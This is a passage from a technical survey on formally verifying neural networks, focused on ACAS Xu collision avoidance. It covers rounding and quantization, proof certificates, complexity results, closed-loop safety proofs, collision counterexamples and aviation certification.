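| Photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

The two tools use differently shaped regions, so their results in the exact-arithmetic columns are not directly comparable. ERAN's rounding allowances multiply through the layers and eliminate most of its proofs on three of the four datasets. Murray's method loses few proofs except on photographs. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a setup calculation of seconds to minutes for each network. In double precision the allowance is so small that neither tool loses any proofs, but in half precision,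 with 11 significant binary digits, neither can prove anything.

The method is incomplete, and its single constant L for the whole network suits small neighbourhoods. The method would probably prove little about an ACAS Xu property that leaves both angles free, because L·ε would be far larger than any margin. Murray also checked his mathematics with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified.

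### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate lets outsiders check an UNSAT answer. The verifier records why each case of its search has no solution, and a much simpler program checks the record. Kaulen and colleagues call such proofs a long-term requirement for the competition.

For a ReLU network, the certificate can be a tree of cases, with a list of weights for each case at the end of a branch. The sum of the case's inequalities, multiplied by these weights, is an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist if the splits have made the case linear and its inequalities have no solution.

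The two-neuron network shows what this looks like. The property is y ≤ 0.6, and the search splits once, on the first neuron. Write h₁ and h₂ for the outputs of the two ReLUs, so that y = h₁ − h₂. When the first neuron is on, a counterexample would have to satisfy

- h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.6, because the property fails
- x − h₁ ≥ 0, because the first neuron passes x through
- h₂ − x ≥ −0.5, because the second ReLU is at least x − 0.5

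With a weight of 1 on each line, every variable cancels and the sum is 0 ≥ 0.1, which is impossible. When the first neuron is off, h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.6, −h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 add up to 0 ≥ 0.6. The certificate consists of the on/off split and six weights. The checker confirms that "on" and "off" cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network or the property, and that the sums are contradictions. If the proof relies on computed bounds such as l and u, those bounds need their own certificates.

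The checker can use exact fractions even if the verifier found the weights in floating point. With rounded weights, the x terms may not cancel exactly and may leave a small remainder, such as 0.000001x. Since x lies between −1 and 1, that remainder can change the sum by at most 0.000001, which is far too little to remove the contradiction 0 ≥ 0.1.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size. Reluplex needed about 570 splits per network to prove property 4 of the ACAS Xu set, and the mixed integer encoding of one network has about 1,500 constraints. Storing one weight per constraint for each case would therefore take about 850,000 numbers, or 7 MB in double precision. Property 1 took tens of thousands of splits, so its proof would take hundreds of megabytes. These are rough upper estimates, because most weights may be zero. Checking is quick by comparison, because each case takes about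 one multiplication for each of the network's 13,305 parameters and the checker does not have to search.

A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier and its solver, but it still describes a network in exact arithmetic. With Murray's altered classifiers, the certifier was formally verified and free of rounding, yet its certificates were false for the network that ran. For a proof to cover the running network, its inequalities have to allow for rounding. If each of the three calculations in the example could be off by 0.001, the first contradiction would weaken from 0 ≥ 0.1 to 0 ≥ 0.097, and the proof would still hold. Doing this for a real network requires a bound on the rounding error on the hardware that will run it.

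## Low-precision networks and quantized inputs compared with full-precision verification

A full-precision verifier assumes exact real arithmetic. Engineers can add an allowance for rounding to it, or they can change the network so that a verifier can model exactly what runs. They can round the inputs to a coarse grid, run the network in small integers, or restrict its weights to +1 and −1, but each change gives up something the original network could do.

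### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Jia and Rinard put a rounding layer in front of an ordinary network f. If q(x) is the grid point nearest to the input x, the new network returns f(q(x)). The weights stay the same, but f now receives only a finite number of different inputs. To check a property, the verifier runs f on every grid point to which some permitted input rounds. The property holds if all the outputs are acceptable. If the output at some grid point is not, any permitted input that rounds to that point is a counterexample.

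The one-input network with the narrow spike shows how this differs from testing. Its output exceeds 1 at the spike, but 1,001 tests missed the spike. If we add a layer that rounds x to the nearest 0.001, the same tests prove that the new network's output never exceeds 1, because they cover every rounded value.

For the aircraft problem, the natural grid is that of the lookup table. Jia and Rinard generated a table with the open-source program HorizontalCAS, using 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four for each of the two speeds. This gives

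32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 grid points

for each combination of τ and previous advisory. They trained two networks for one such combination and checked property 9, which requires a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby. The comparison is with ReluVal, the verifier that splits the input box. ReluVal ran on several processor cores and the enumeration on one.

| | Five layers of 50 neurons | Seven layers of 100 neurons |
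|---|---|---|
| Same advisory as the table, on grid points | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Enumeration, 60 points for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

On the larger network, the 60-point check was about 85,000 times faster than ReluVal. The last row is a more useful measure, because one pass over the whole grid can settle every property at once. That pass was 200 times faster than ReluVal on the larger network but less than twice as fast on the smaller one. These comparisons also use a tool from 2018. In 2025, nnenum needed only about three seconds for property 9 on the published network.

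The 60-point check seems to have missed some points. Property 9 allows the direction θ to range from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid angles are 0.157 apart. Two grid angles, −0.314 and −0.157, lie inside that range, but the verifier must also check −0.471 because an input with θ = −0.4 rounds to it. With three angles, one heading and six pairs of speeds, the total would be a multiple of 18, which 60 is not. The method's definition includes the missing points, and adding them would bring the total to 90 and take almost no extra time.

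Enumeration works for any type of network because it only requires running the network on each input. If the verifier uses the same implementation as the aircraft, the result accounts for every rounding error.

The main drawback of the rounding layer is that the network no longer interpolates between grid points. The layer slows the network by only about 2% and doesn't change its outputs at grid points, so the accuracy figures above are unaffected. But real encounters fall between grid points, and Jia and Rinard did not measure the loss there. They argue that it is acceptable because the original table also used the nearest point and performed well in simulation. However, Julian and colleagues thought their network had fewer near collisions than the table because it interpolated smoothly, which a rounding layer prevents. The grid is also coarse enough that rounding the direction by half a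 step, or 4.5 degrees, shifts the position of an intruder 10,000 feet away by nearly 800 feet.

Jia and Rinard did not test the 45 published networks, and the lookup table those networks approximate is not public. The speeds in their grid stop at 200 feet per second, whereas property 1 concerns an aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The original table has 120 million states, so at the rate they measured, one core could check all 45 networks in about a minute.

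More inputs soon make enumeration impossible. The five inputs here have about 15 grid values each on average. With the same average and the same speed per point, the times would be:

| Inputs | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 860,672 | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 | 7 × 10¹¹ | 4 days |
| 15 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 9,000 years |

Enumeration therefore fails on images, as input splitting does.

### Rounding inside the network

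Many cheap processors handle only whole numbers, so engineers convert networks to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value as a whole-number multiple of a fixed step. With F fractional bits, the step is 2^(−F). The format Q4.4, for example, has four bits before the binary point, including the sign, and four after it, so it covers −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625.

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a small example of what this can change:

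y = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂).

The property is that y is at least 2.7 when x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498. It holds in real arithmetic, where y is 2.745. With six fractional bits, each step is 1/64, and the inputs round down to 47 and 31 steps. The two ReLUs then output 1 and 171 steps, so y is 172/64, or about 2.69, and the property fails with the same weights.

A mixed integer program can represent this arithmetic exactly. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, showed how in 2022. Multiplying a weight by a value doubles the number of fractional bits, so after computing the weighted sum p, the processor drops the last F bits. It then limits the result to the largest value it can store, M, and applies the ReLU:

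k = p / 2ᶠ rounded down, and then h = max(0, min(M, k)).

Limiting the result in this way is called saturation. With 8 bits, M is 127 steps. The "max" and "min" need binary variables, much as an ordinary ReLU does. For the rounding, Mistry and colleagues make k a whole-number variable and add

p / 2ᶠ − c ≤ k ≤ p / 2ᶠ,

where c is a constant slightly below 1. For example, if p = 55 and F = 2, then p / 2ᶠ = 13.75. With c = 0.75, k must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it can only be 13. The constant has to be at least 1 − 2⁻ᶠ, the largest fraction that rounding can remove. With a smaller c there might be no whole number in the interval, and the solver could report a proof for a network that has a counterexample.

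Their recommended constant is so close to 1 that it can cause the opposite problem. With 16-bit numbers it leaves a margin of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is smaller than the 10⁻⁹ tolerance they let Gurobi use when checking whether a value is whole. When no rounding is needed, the solver could therefore choose a k one step too low. This can only add behaviour, so it might produce a false counterexample but not a false proof. For a single number format, a slightly smaller constant would avoid the problem.

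The quantized encoding needs more integer variables than the real-valued one. A neuron that is always on needs no binary variable in real arithmetic, but it still needs k in the quantized encoding. The program for an 8-bit ACAS Xu network has 15,480 variables, compared with roughly 900 in the standard real-valued encoding. *QVIP* (2022) also applies integer programming to quantized networks.

### Solving the problem bit by bit

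A bit-vector solver represents an 8-bit number as eight true/false variables and translates the arithmetic into logic. Rounding down is simple because the solver drops the last bits. Addition is harder because a carry can pass through every bit, and most neurons in an ACAS Xu network add up 50 products. An integer program handles the whole sum in one equation but needs an extra variable for the rounding.

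Sena and colleagues apply this idea to the network's source code, an approach associated with the tool QNNVerifier. They write the network as a fixed-point C program, with one instruction that restricts the inputs and another that states the property to verify. Frama-C computes an interval for every variable, and the model checker ESBMC turns the code into a formula for a bit-vector solver. On their small classifiers, the intervals made some proofs up to 100 times faster but did not speed up the search for counterexamples.

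Mistry and colleagues compared their integer program with an existing bit-vector encoding. The table shows how many queries each method solved within the time limit, which was one minute per query for the first network and one hour for the others.

| Network | Queries | MIP, one thread | MIP, eight threads | Bit-vector solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers of 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
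| Digits, ten hidden layers of 10 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 0 |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 256 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 0 |
| Vehicle collision prediction | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| ACAS Xu, properties 1 to 4 | 180 | 140 | 160 | 175 |

The integer program did far better on the digit classifiers, but the bit-vector solver solved more of the aircraft queries. On the aircraft queries that each method solved, the integer program took an average of 89 seconds with one thread and 17 with eight, while the bit-vector solver took 230. The integer program's median with one thread was only 3.4 seconds, so it tended either to finish quickly or to fail to finish. Mistry and colleagues suspect that the single-threaded search got stuck in an unproductive part of the tree. With eight threads, Gurobi ran several searches with different settings. The wide input regions of the aircraft properties may also have contributed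 by leaving many neurons unstable.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, improved the bit-vector encoding by removing values known in advance and using as few bits as possible for each variable, and reported speedups of up to three orders of magnitude. Mistry and colleagues then ran their integer program on the same 800 queries about images of digits and clothing, with 6-bit numbers and a limit of 180 seconds. It solved all of them, while the improved bit-vector method timed out on 288. The median times were nearly equal, at about five seconds, so the difference came from the hard cases. Henzinger and colleagues had expected methods based on linear programming to be extremely inefficient here, because rounding turns the ReLU into a step function with a huge number of steps. Mistry and colleagues' encoding uses a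 single integer variable for all the steps instead of listing them.

Sena and colleagues proved property 1 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 32-bit numbers with four fractional bits. Marabou, working on the original real-valued networks, failed to prove it on 13. Neurify also proved all 45 and was usually faster with many processors, but with a single thread it was slower on 24 of them.

These aircraft results are weak evidence about the original networks. Sena and colleagues used 28 integer bits, which they say the networks need to avoid overflow, while Mistry and colleagues used four. Even if 28 is a cautious estimate, many neurons in the 8-bit version may saturate, and Mistry and colleagues do not report how often that version gives the same advisory as the original.

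Solvers may also have been unnecessary. Sena and colleagues scale inputs to lie between 0 and 1. With four fractional bits, each input has only 17 possible values, so five inputs have 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, combinations. At the speed Jia and Rinard measured, running a network on all of them would take about a second, and Property 1 would cover fewer than 2,000 of them. The 8-bit networks have the same number of fractional bits and also need scaled inputs, because their format cannot store a distance in feet. Checking every combination would therefore probably be faster than either kind of solver on this benchmark, though not on images.

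### A verdict for each number of bits

A proof that a real-valued network is robust or vulnerable may not hold for a quantized version. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner reported in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020) that adding bits can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust.

Sena and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked properties at every width from 6 or 7 bits to 32. They used two networks, one that identifies iris flowers from four measurements and one that recognises vowels in 5 by 5 pixel images.

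| Robustness property | Holds at | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Iris versicolor, region 40% of the input range | 6, 8 and 12–32 bits | 7 and 9–11 bits |
| Iris setosa, region 50% of the input range | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8–31 bits |
| Letter A, region size 20 | 7–13 bits | 14–32 bits, with timeouts at 17 and 20 |

Sena and colleagues suggest that these properties are close to failing, so a small rounding error can change the verdict. Most of their other properties had the same verdict at every width.

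A robustness property can also hold because the network has become useless. All of the iris network's robustness properties hold at 6 bits, but this format has no fractional bits. Measurements scaled to between 0 and 1 become 0 or 1, so the network probably no longer reacts to most changes in them. Engineers therefore need to check accuracy as well as robustness, and to repeat verification whenever they change the number format.

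Storing weights as whole numbers creates another risk, because an attacker who changes one bit in memory can change a weight greatly. For example, flipping the first bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 3 into −125. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) is about such attacks.

### Whether rounding makes the problem harder

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Verification in exact arithmetic is only NP-complete, so the result seemed to explain why tools for quantized networks lagged behind.

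Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this reading is too broad, because the hardness proof treats the number of bits as part of the input. A bit count of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but a number in that format is a million bits long, so writing down a counterexample may take exponential time. If the network already has a fixed format, such as 8 bits, a counterexample is short and anyone can check it by running the network. The problem is then NP-complete, even for properties about individual bits. For linear properties, such as the ten for ACAS Xu, it is NP-complete even when the number of bits is part of the input.

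Verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-complete in some settings. Alsmann and colleagues prove this for fixed-point networks when the bit width is part of the problem instance and the property refers to bits. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) shows it for networks that process graphs.

### Networks with weights of +1 and −1

In a binary network, the extreme case of quantization, every weight and every neuron's output is +1 or −1. The output depends only on whether the neuron's weighted sum is negative. An ordinary SAT solver can handle such a network because each neuron only counts how many inputs match their weights and compares that count with a threshold.

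Suppose a neuron has five inputs, weights of +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, and no bias. Each input adds 1 to the sum if its sign matches the weight's and subtracts 1 if it does not. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least three of these statements are true:

x₁ is +1, x₂ is +1, x₃ is −1, x₄ is +1, x₅ is −1.

At least three of five statements are true if every group of three contains at least one true statement. There are ten such groups, so ten clauses express the condition. With 50 inputs and a threshold of 25, the same method would take about 10¹⁴ clauses. Practical methods add variables that store a running count, or use a solver that supports counting constraints directly.

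The solver does no floating-point arithmetic, so it has no tolerances that could hide a mistake. But relaxations work badly on binary neurons. If the weighted sum ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest convex relaxation allows any output from −1 to 1 when the sum is 0. This may help explain why α,β-CROWN could not prove any of the binary traffic-sign properties in the 2025 competition.

Restricting each weight to two values limits what a network of a given size can represent. Henzinger and colleagues say that SAT solvers can handle binary networks of "decent size", but that such networks are not very common in practice. A binary ACAS Xu network would also need several true/false variables for each input, because aircraft distances and angles are not naturally +1 or −1. According to Mistry and colleagues, a 2021 extension of Marabou accepts a mix of binary and ordinary weights, which would let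 engineers keep more precision where they need it.

### The approaches side by side

The speeds below come from different machines, networks and properties, so they are only roughly comparable. The dash marks the one approach with no aircraft result.

| Approach | What the proof covers | Speed on the aircraft problem | Accuracy lost | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | the network in exact real arithmetic | all 186 competition queries, within 116 seconds each | none | 138 million parameters, for narrow properties |
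| Input quantization | the network with its rounding layer, as implemented | the whole grid in under a second per network | none on grid points, unmeasured between them | 62,000 parameters and five inputs |
| Fixed point, MIP | the fixed-point network, within the solver's tolerances | 160 of 180 queries, within an hour each | unreported for ACAS Xu | 269,000 parameters |
| Fixed point, bit-vector solver | the fixed-point network, bit for bit | 175 of 180 queries, within an hour each | unreported for ACAS Xu | ACAS Xu and small image classifiers |
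| Binary weights, SAT solver | the binary network, bit for bit | – | depends on retraining with two-valued weights | "decent size", according to Henzinger and colleagues |

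## What network properties say about avoiding collisions

Proving all ten ACAS Xu properties, even with every rounding error accounted for, would not show that the aircraft stay apart. Each property concerns one output from one network at one moment, while a collision results from a minute or more of outputs, one per second, as both aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer, like Jia and Rinard, call the properties "sanity checks" for this reason.

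A network can satisfy the property that forbids "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter, and the aircraft can still fly into the intruder. For example, the network could alternate each second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Every advisory is a turn, so the property holds, but the heading only swings back and forth by three degrees.

The properties also do not cover most encounters, and six of the ten apply to one network each. In flight, the previous advisory and the time τ until loss of vertical separation keep changing, so the system switches between networks. A statement about a single network's inputs and outputs does not account for this switching, for errors in measured positions, or for the seconds a pilot may take to respond.

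### Following the aircraft from second to second

Closed-loop verification treats the network and the two aircraft as one system, in which each advisory changes the motion and the motion changes the next input. The event to rule out is a near mid-air collision, which means that the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Julian and Kochenderfer's method has five steps:

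1. Divide all possible encounters into small boxes, called cells.
2. For every cell and every network, use a verifier to find each advisory that the network gives anywhere in the cell.
3. Start with the cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each of these cells and each of its possible advisories, compute where the aircraft could be one second later. The cells that this region touches form the reachable set for the next second.
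5. Repeat step 4 until the reachable set includes a collision cell or stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no collision cell, it will never contain one, so the proof covers all later times.

Suppose each cell covers a 10-foot range of relative height and a 1-foot-per-second range of vertical speed. An intruder is flying level, 200 to 210 feet above an aircraft that is climbing at 0 to 1 foot per second. The advisory is to descend, which Julian and Kochenderfer model as a downward acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared. After one second, the intruder is 205.1 to 216.1 feet above the aircraft, which is now descending at 11.2 to 12.2 feet per second. These ranges overlap four cells, and the next step starts from the whole of each, so it includes relative heights that cannot occur after one second, such as 201 feet.

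These errors build up from one second to the next. The method also assumes that the network could give any of a cell's possible advisories at every point in the cell. It is therefore sound but incomplete, and a collision cell in the reachable set does not prove that a collision can happen.

### Proofs for two simplified systems

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two open-source systems they built, not to the 45 published networks, because parts of the real ACAS X family were not public. Both systems were inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. All their networks have five hidden layers of 25 neurons each, and they used ReluVal to find the possible advisories.

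| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 3 |
| Held fixed | intruder flies level | speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Proven separation | 390 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |

VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are both safe if the aircraft follows every advisory at once, at exactly the expected rate, and the intruder does not manoeuvre. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed these assumptions. VerticalCAS remained provably safe when the aircraft's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. HorizontalCAS tolerated almost no variation in the turn rates. After they retrained it with a lower penalty for alerts, it could tolerate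 variations of 0.2 degrees per second in both aircraft's turns, but it alerted more often.

An attempt to prove HorizontalCAS safe failed when the two aircraft had equal speeds. This was partly due to the method's own errors, but no network can guarantee safety against an intruder at least as fast and agile as the aircraft, because the intruder can chase it into a collision.

Pilot delay produced a failure much like the zigzag above. With a three-second delay, VerticalCAS could advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the aircraft had climbed past the intruder, the system would reverse its advice, and the pilot would again be following the previous advisory. The proof succeeded again when the system was not allowed to reverse more than once. HorizontalCAS had a similar problem when position measurements could be wrong by 5%, because in many cells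 it could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn regardless of the previous advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest the same remedy but do not report a proof with it.

An input-output property can still help to show that aircraft stay apart if it is derived from how they move. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out where each advisory is safe to give, then used Reluplex to check whether the network ever gave it anywhere else. They found thousands of unsafe advisories in networks trained for an invented collision-avoidance policy.

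### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 published networks themselves, over their full range of distances, angles and speeds. They used a rounding layer like Jia and Rinard's, but applied it to the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft. They also searched in the opposite direction:

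1. Divide all the collision states into boxes.
2. For each box and the advisory that led into it, compute the exact set of states one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that set, and keep the states where a network gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that box. If one of them has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path to a collision.

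Searching backwards saves work because most distant encounters never come close to a collision, but a forward search has to follow them all. The second step can be exact because a one-second turn at a fixed rate is a linear transformation of the positions and velocities, and its inverse is easy to compute. The third step needs no neural network verifier, since it only runs the networks.

Because these paths were found in the system with rounding, Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collided, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

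The goal was to prove the system safe. Rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 boxes of collision states to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. The paper describes four such cases in detail.

| Aircraft speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | Final distance (ft) | What happened |
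|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 | 309 | the aircraft turned as soon as the intruder was in range, but too slowly |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 | 254 | the aircraft turned back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 498.5 | the aircraft kept turning right in the last seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 159 | under 500 | the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just before the collision |

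The second case is the most troubling, because the system caused the collision. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path. Given the published starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away if the aircraft had flown straight. The networks advised a right turn when the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, and kept the aircraft turning right until the two collided.

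In the fourth case, the advisory switched as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. None of the ten properties compares a network's outputs at two inputs, so none could have detected this problem.

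The third case is weaker evidence than the others. The aircraft used ten of the 45 networks in 75 seconds and ended up only 1.5 feet inside the collision limit. Bak and Tran also list 50 seconds as one of the nine values of τ, whereas Katz and colleagues list 40. If 40 is right, Bak and Tran used the wrong network for about ten of the 75 seconds, and the collision might not occur with the right one. This discrepancy doesn't affect the other three cases, because τ is zero throughout them.

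### What the counterexamples depend on

Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys instantly and exactly, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. These ideal conditions make collisions easier to avoid, so the counterexamples are more convincing evidence that the system is not safe in general.

The counterexamples give little indication of how often such collisions would occur. When Bak and Tran sampled encounters evenly over the whole operating range, with both aircraft at the same altitude, about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. The average was 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking. The first two cases also involve an aircraft flying at less than 100 miles per hour and an intruder near the speed of sound, a combination that must be rare.

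The fourth case is more ordinary, with speeds of about 76 and 266 miles per hour. Random testing would probably have missed it. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the intruder in this case was flying at 390.

Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. With the aircraft's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, as in HorizontalCAS, and proved safety in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. That is at most 2.2 processor-hours, compared with 227 for HorizontalCAS, even though the published networks are larger. But these proofs apply only to the networks with a rounding layer in front, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covers networks without one.

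### Whether the original table has the same faults

Bak and Tran report no tests of the original table, which is not public, so it is unknown whether the table leads to the same collisions. It may lead to some of them but not others.

Compressing the table into a network probably had little to do with the first collision. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, so a perfect copy of the table could hardly have done better. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding an advisory not to turn.

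The fourth looks more like a fault of the network. A table also stores separate entries for −π and π, but dynamic programming should give them nearly the same scores because they describe the same encounter. The network's training doesn't force its outputs at −π and π to agree.

The second could have either cause. The table minimises expected cost over many possible movements of the intruder, so it may recommend a turn that works well on average but leads to a collision if the intruder never changes course. The table did not prevent every collision. In the simulations from the compression work, which included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, the table and the final networks had almost equal near-collision rates. However, the collisions may happen in different encounters, since a network can prevent some of the table's collisions while causing new ones.

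### Aircraft in the closed-loop competition

Closed-loop tools have their own annual comparison, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, but none of the benchmarks uses the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The benchmark closest to ACAS Xu is a version of VerticalCAS with nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The other two flight benchmarks, Airplane and Quadrotor, test whether a network can control a single aircraft and include no intruder aircraft.

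In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft descending towards it. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds. In the full benchmark, the pilot can choose among several accelerations after most advisories. The tools ran a simplified variant that fixes the choice, either to the middle value or to the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

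| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration, descending at 19.5 or 22.5 ft/s | holds | holds | holds |
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated | violated |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration, 19.5 ft/s | holds | holds | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated | – |
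| Airplane | violated | violated | violated |
| Quadrotor | holds, 33 s | holds, 58 min | unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, has no results on these three benchmarks. Each VerticalCAS answer took less than half a second.

The violations in VerticalCAS are less alarming than they look because the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other in altitude while they are still well apart horizontally. The encounter starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the check covers only the first ten seconds.

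No network could have satisfied the requirement at the two fastest descents. The strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows is a third of gravity. If the intruder starts 129 feet below an aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second, an immediate pull-up at that acceleration still leaves the two 99.5 feet apart after two seconds. These results are useful for comparing the tools but are poor evidence of the networks' quality.

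Closed-loop benchmarks are still small. Sasaki and colleagues say that none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and that the set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025. JuliaReach could prove the Quadrotor requirement only when the range of starting positions and velocities was narrowed to a hundredth of its original width.

### Keeping the table as a fallback

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by using the network only where it agrees with the table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hybrid system that switches between a network and a small part of the table.

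Before flight, the engineers divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. For each box, a verifier finds every advisory the network can give. The network passes in that box if the table gives each of those advisories at at least one corner. If the network fails, or the verifier cannot determine whether it passes, the system stores the box and that part of the table. In flight, the switch uses the table whenever the current state is in a stored box.

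Damour and colleagues tested this with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast incomplete verifier settled many of them in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another exact tool then took 48 to 63 hours on the rest, depending on the network. The stored boxes took up less than 1 MB. The full range of speeds has about 37 million boxes, so at the same rate the exact tools would run for eight months or more. Damour and colleagues argue that the fixed speeds are usually the worst case, but Bak and Tran found collisions at very different speeds, which is a reason to check other speeds too.

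The design proves that the system follows the table, not that aircraft stay apart, so the system would keep any faults in the table. At the boundary between two advisories, a box may also permit both a left and a right turn, so a network could pass every check and still alternate between them.

Other researchers have tried to build the safety requirement into the network. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes a network whose structure prevents it from giving an advisory after which the aircraft could no longer be guaranteed to avoid a collision. In a test on vertical advisories, this structure did not reduce accuracy. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) considers how probable a collision is under a probabilistic model of the aircraft's motion, rather than whether one is possible. This suits a problem in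 which some collisions are unavoidable, but the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

### What aviation authorities accept as evidence

A manufacturer must convince the authorities that its product meets the certification rules, normally by following recognised standards. According to Damour and colleagues, the existing standards do not suit software that learns from data. They also consider the ten properties insufficient for certification, because nobody has linked them to the requirements in the ACAS Xu standard. They instead treat the standard's table as the requirement, so that a verifier can check whether a network agrees with it.

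Such a proof is only one part of an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to its evidence. The case for the hybrid system has 120 elements, including flight simulations that compare the hybrid with the table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies to ACAS Xu similar arguments based on a standard that a joint group of the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE was then drafting.

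The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined where formal proofs could support "learning assurance", its term for evidence that a developer has trained and tested a model properly. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, presents the results of EASA's project with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. According to EASA's announcement, the report addresses objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. In slides from Collins, Cofer (2023) describes formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for some of these objectives, which is not a general acceptance of proofs.

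ForMuLA's test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment, so it involved no sequence of advisories or second aircraft. The stability of a trained model is close to local robustness, which existing verifiers can prove for small networks. A manufacturer could therefore use a verifier to meet one objective but still need other evidence that the complete system avoids collisions.

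ACAS Xu was one of three test cases in EASA's later MLEAP project, alongside speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection of aircraft. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the agency's concept papers form the basis of its guidance on machine learning and identify where further research must find practical ways to show compliance. EASA planned to use the project's findings in its rulemaking task on artificial intelligence, RMT.0742, and in its work with EUROCAE.

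Research on both routes to approval has continued. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the path to regulatory acceptance, cites network verification and methods for estimating collision risk by simulation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) again considers using a fallback to certify neural networks.
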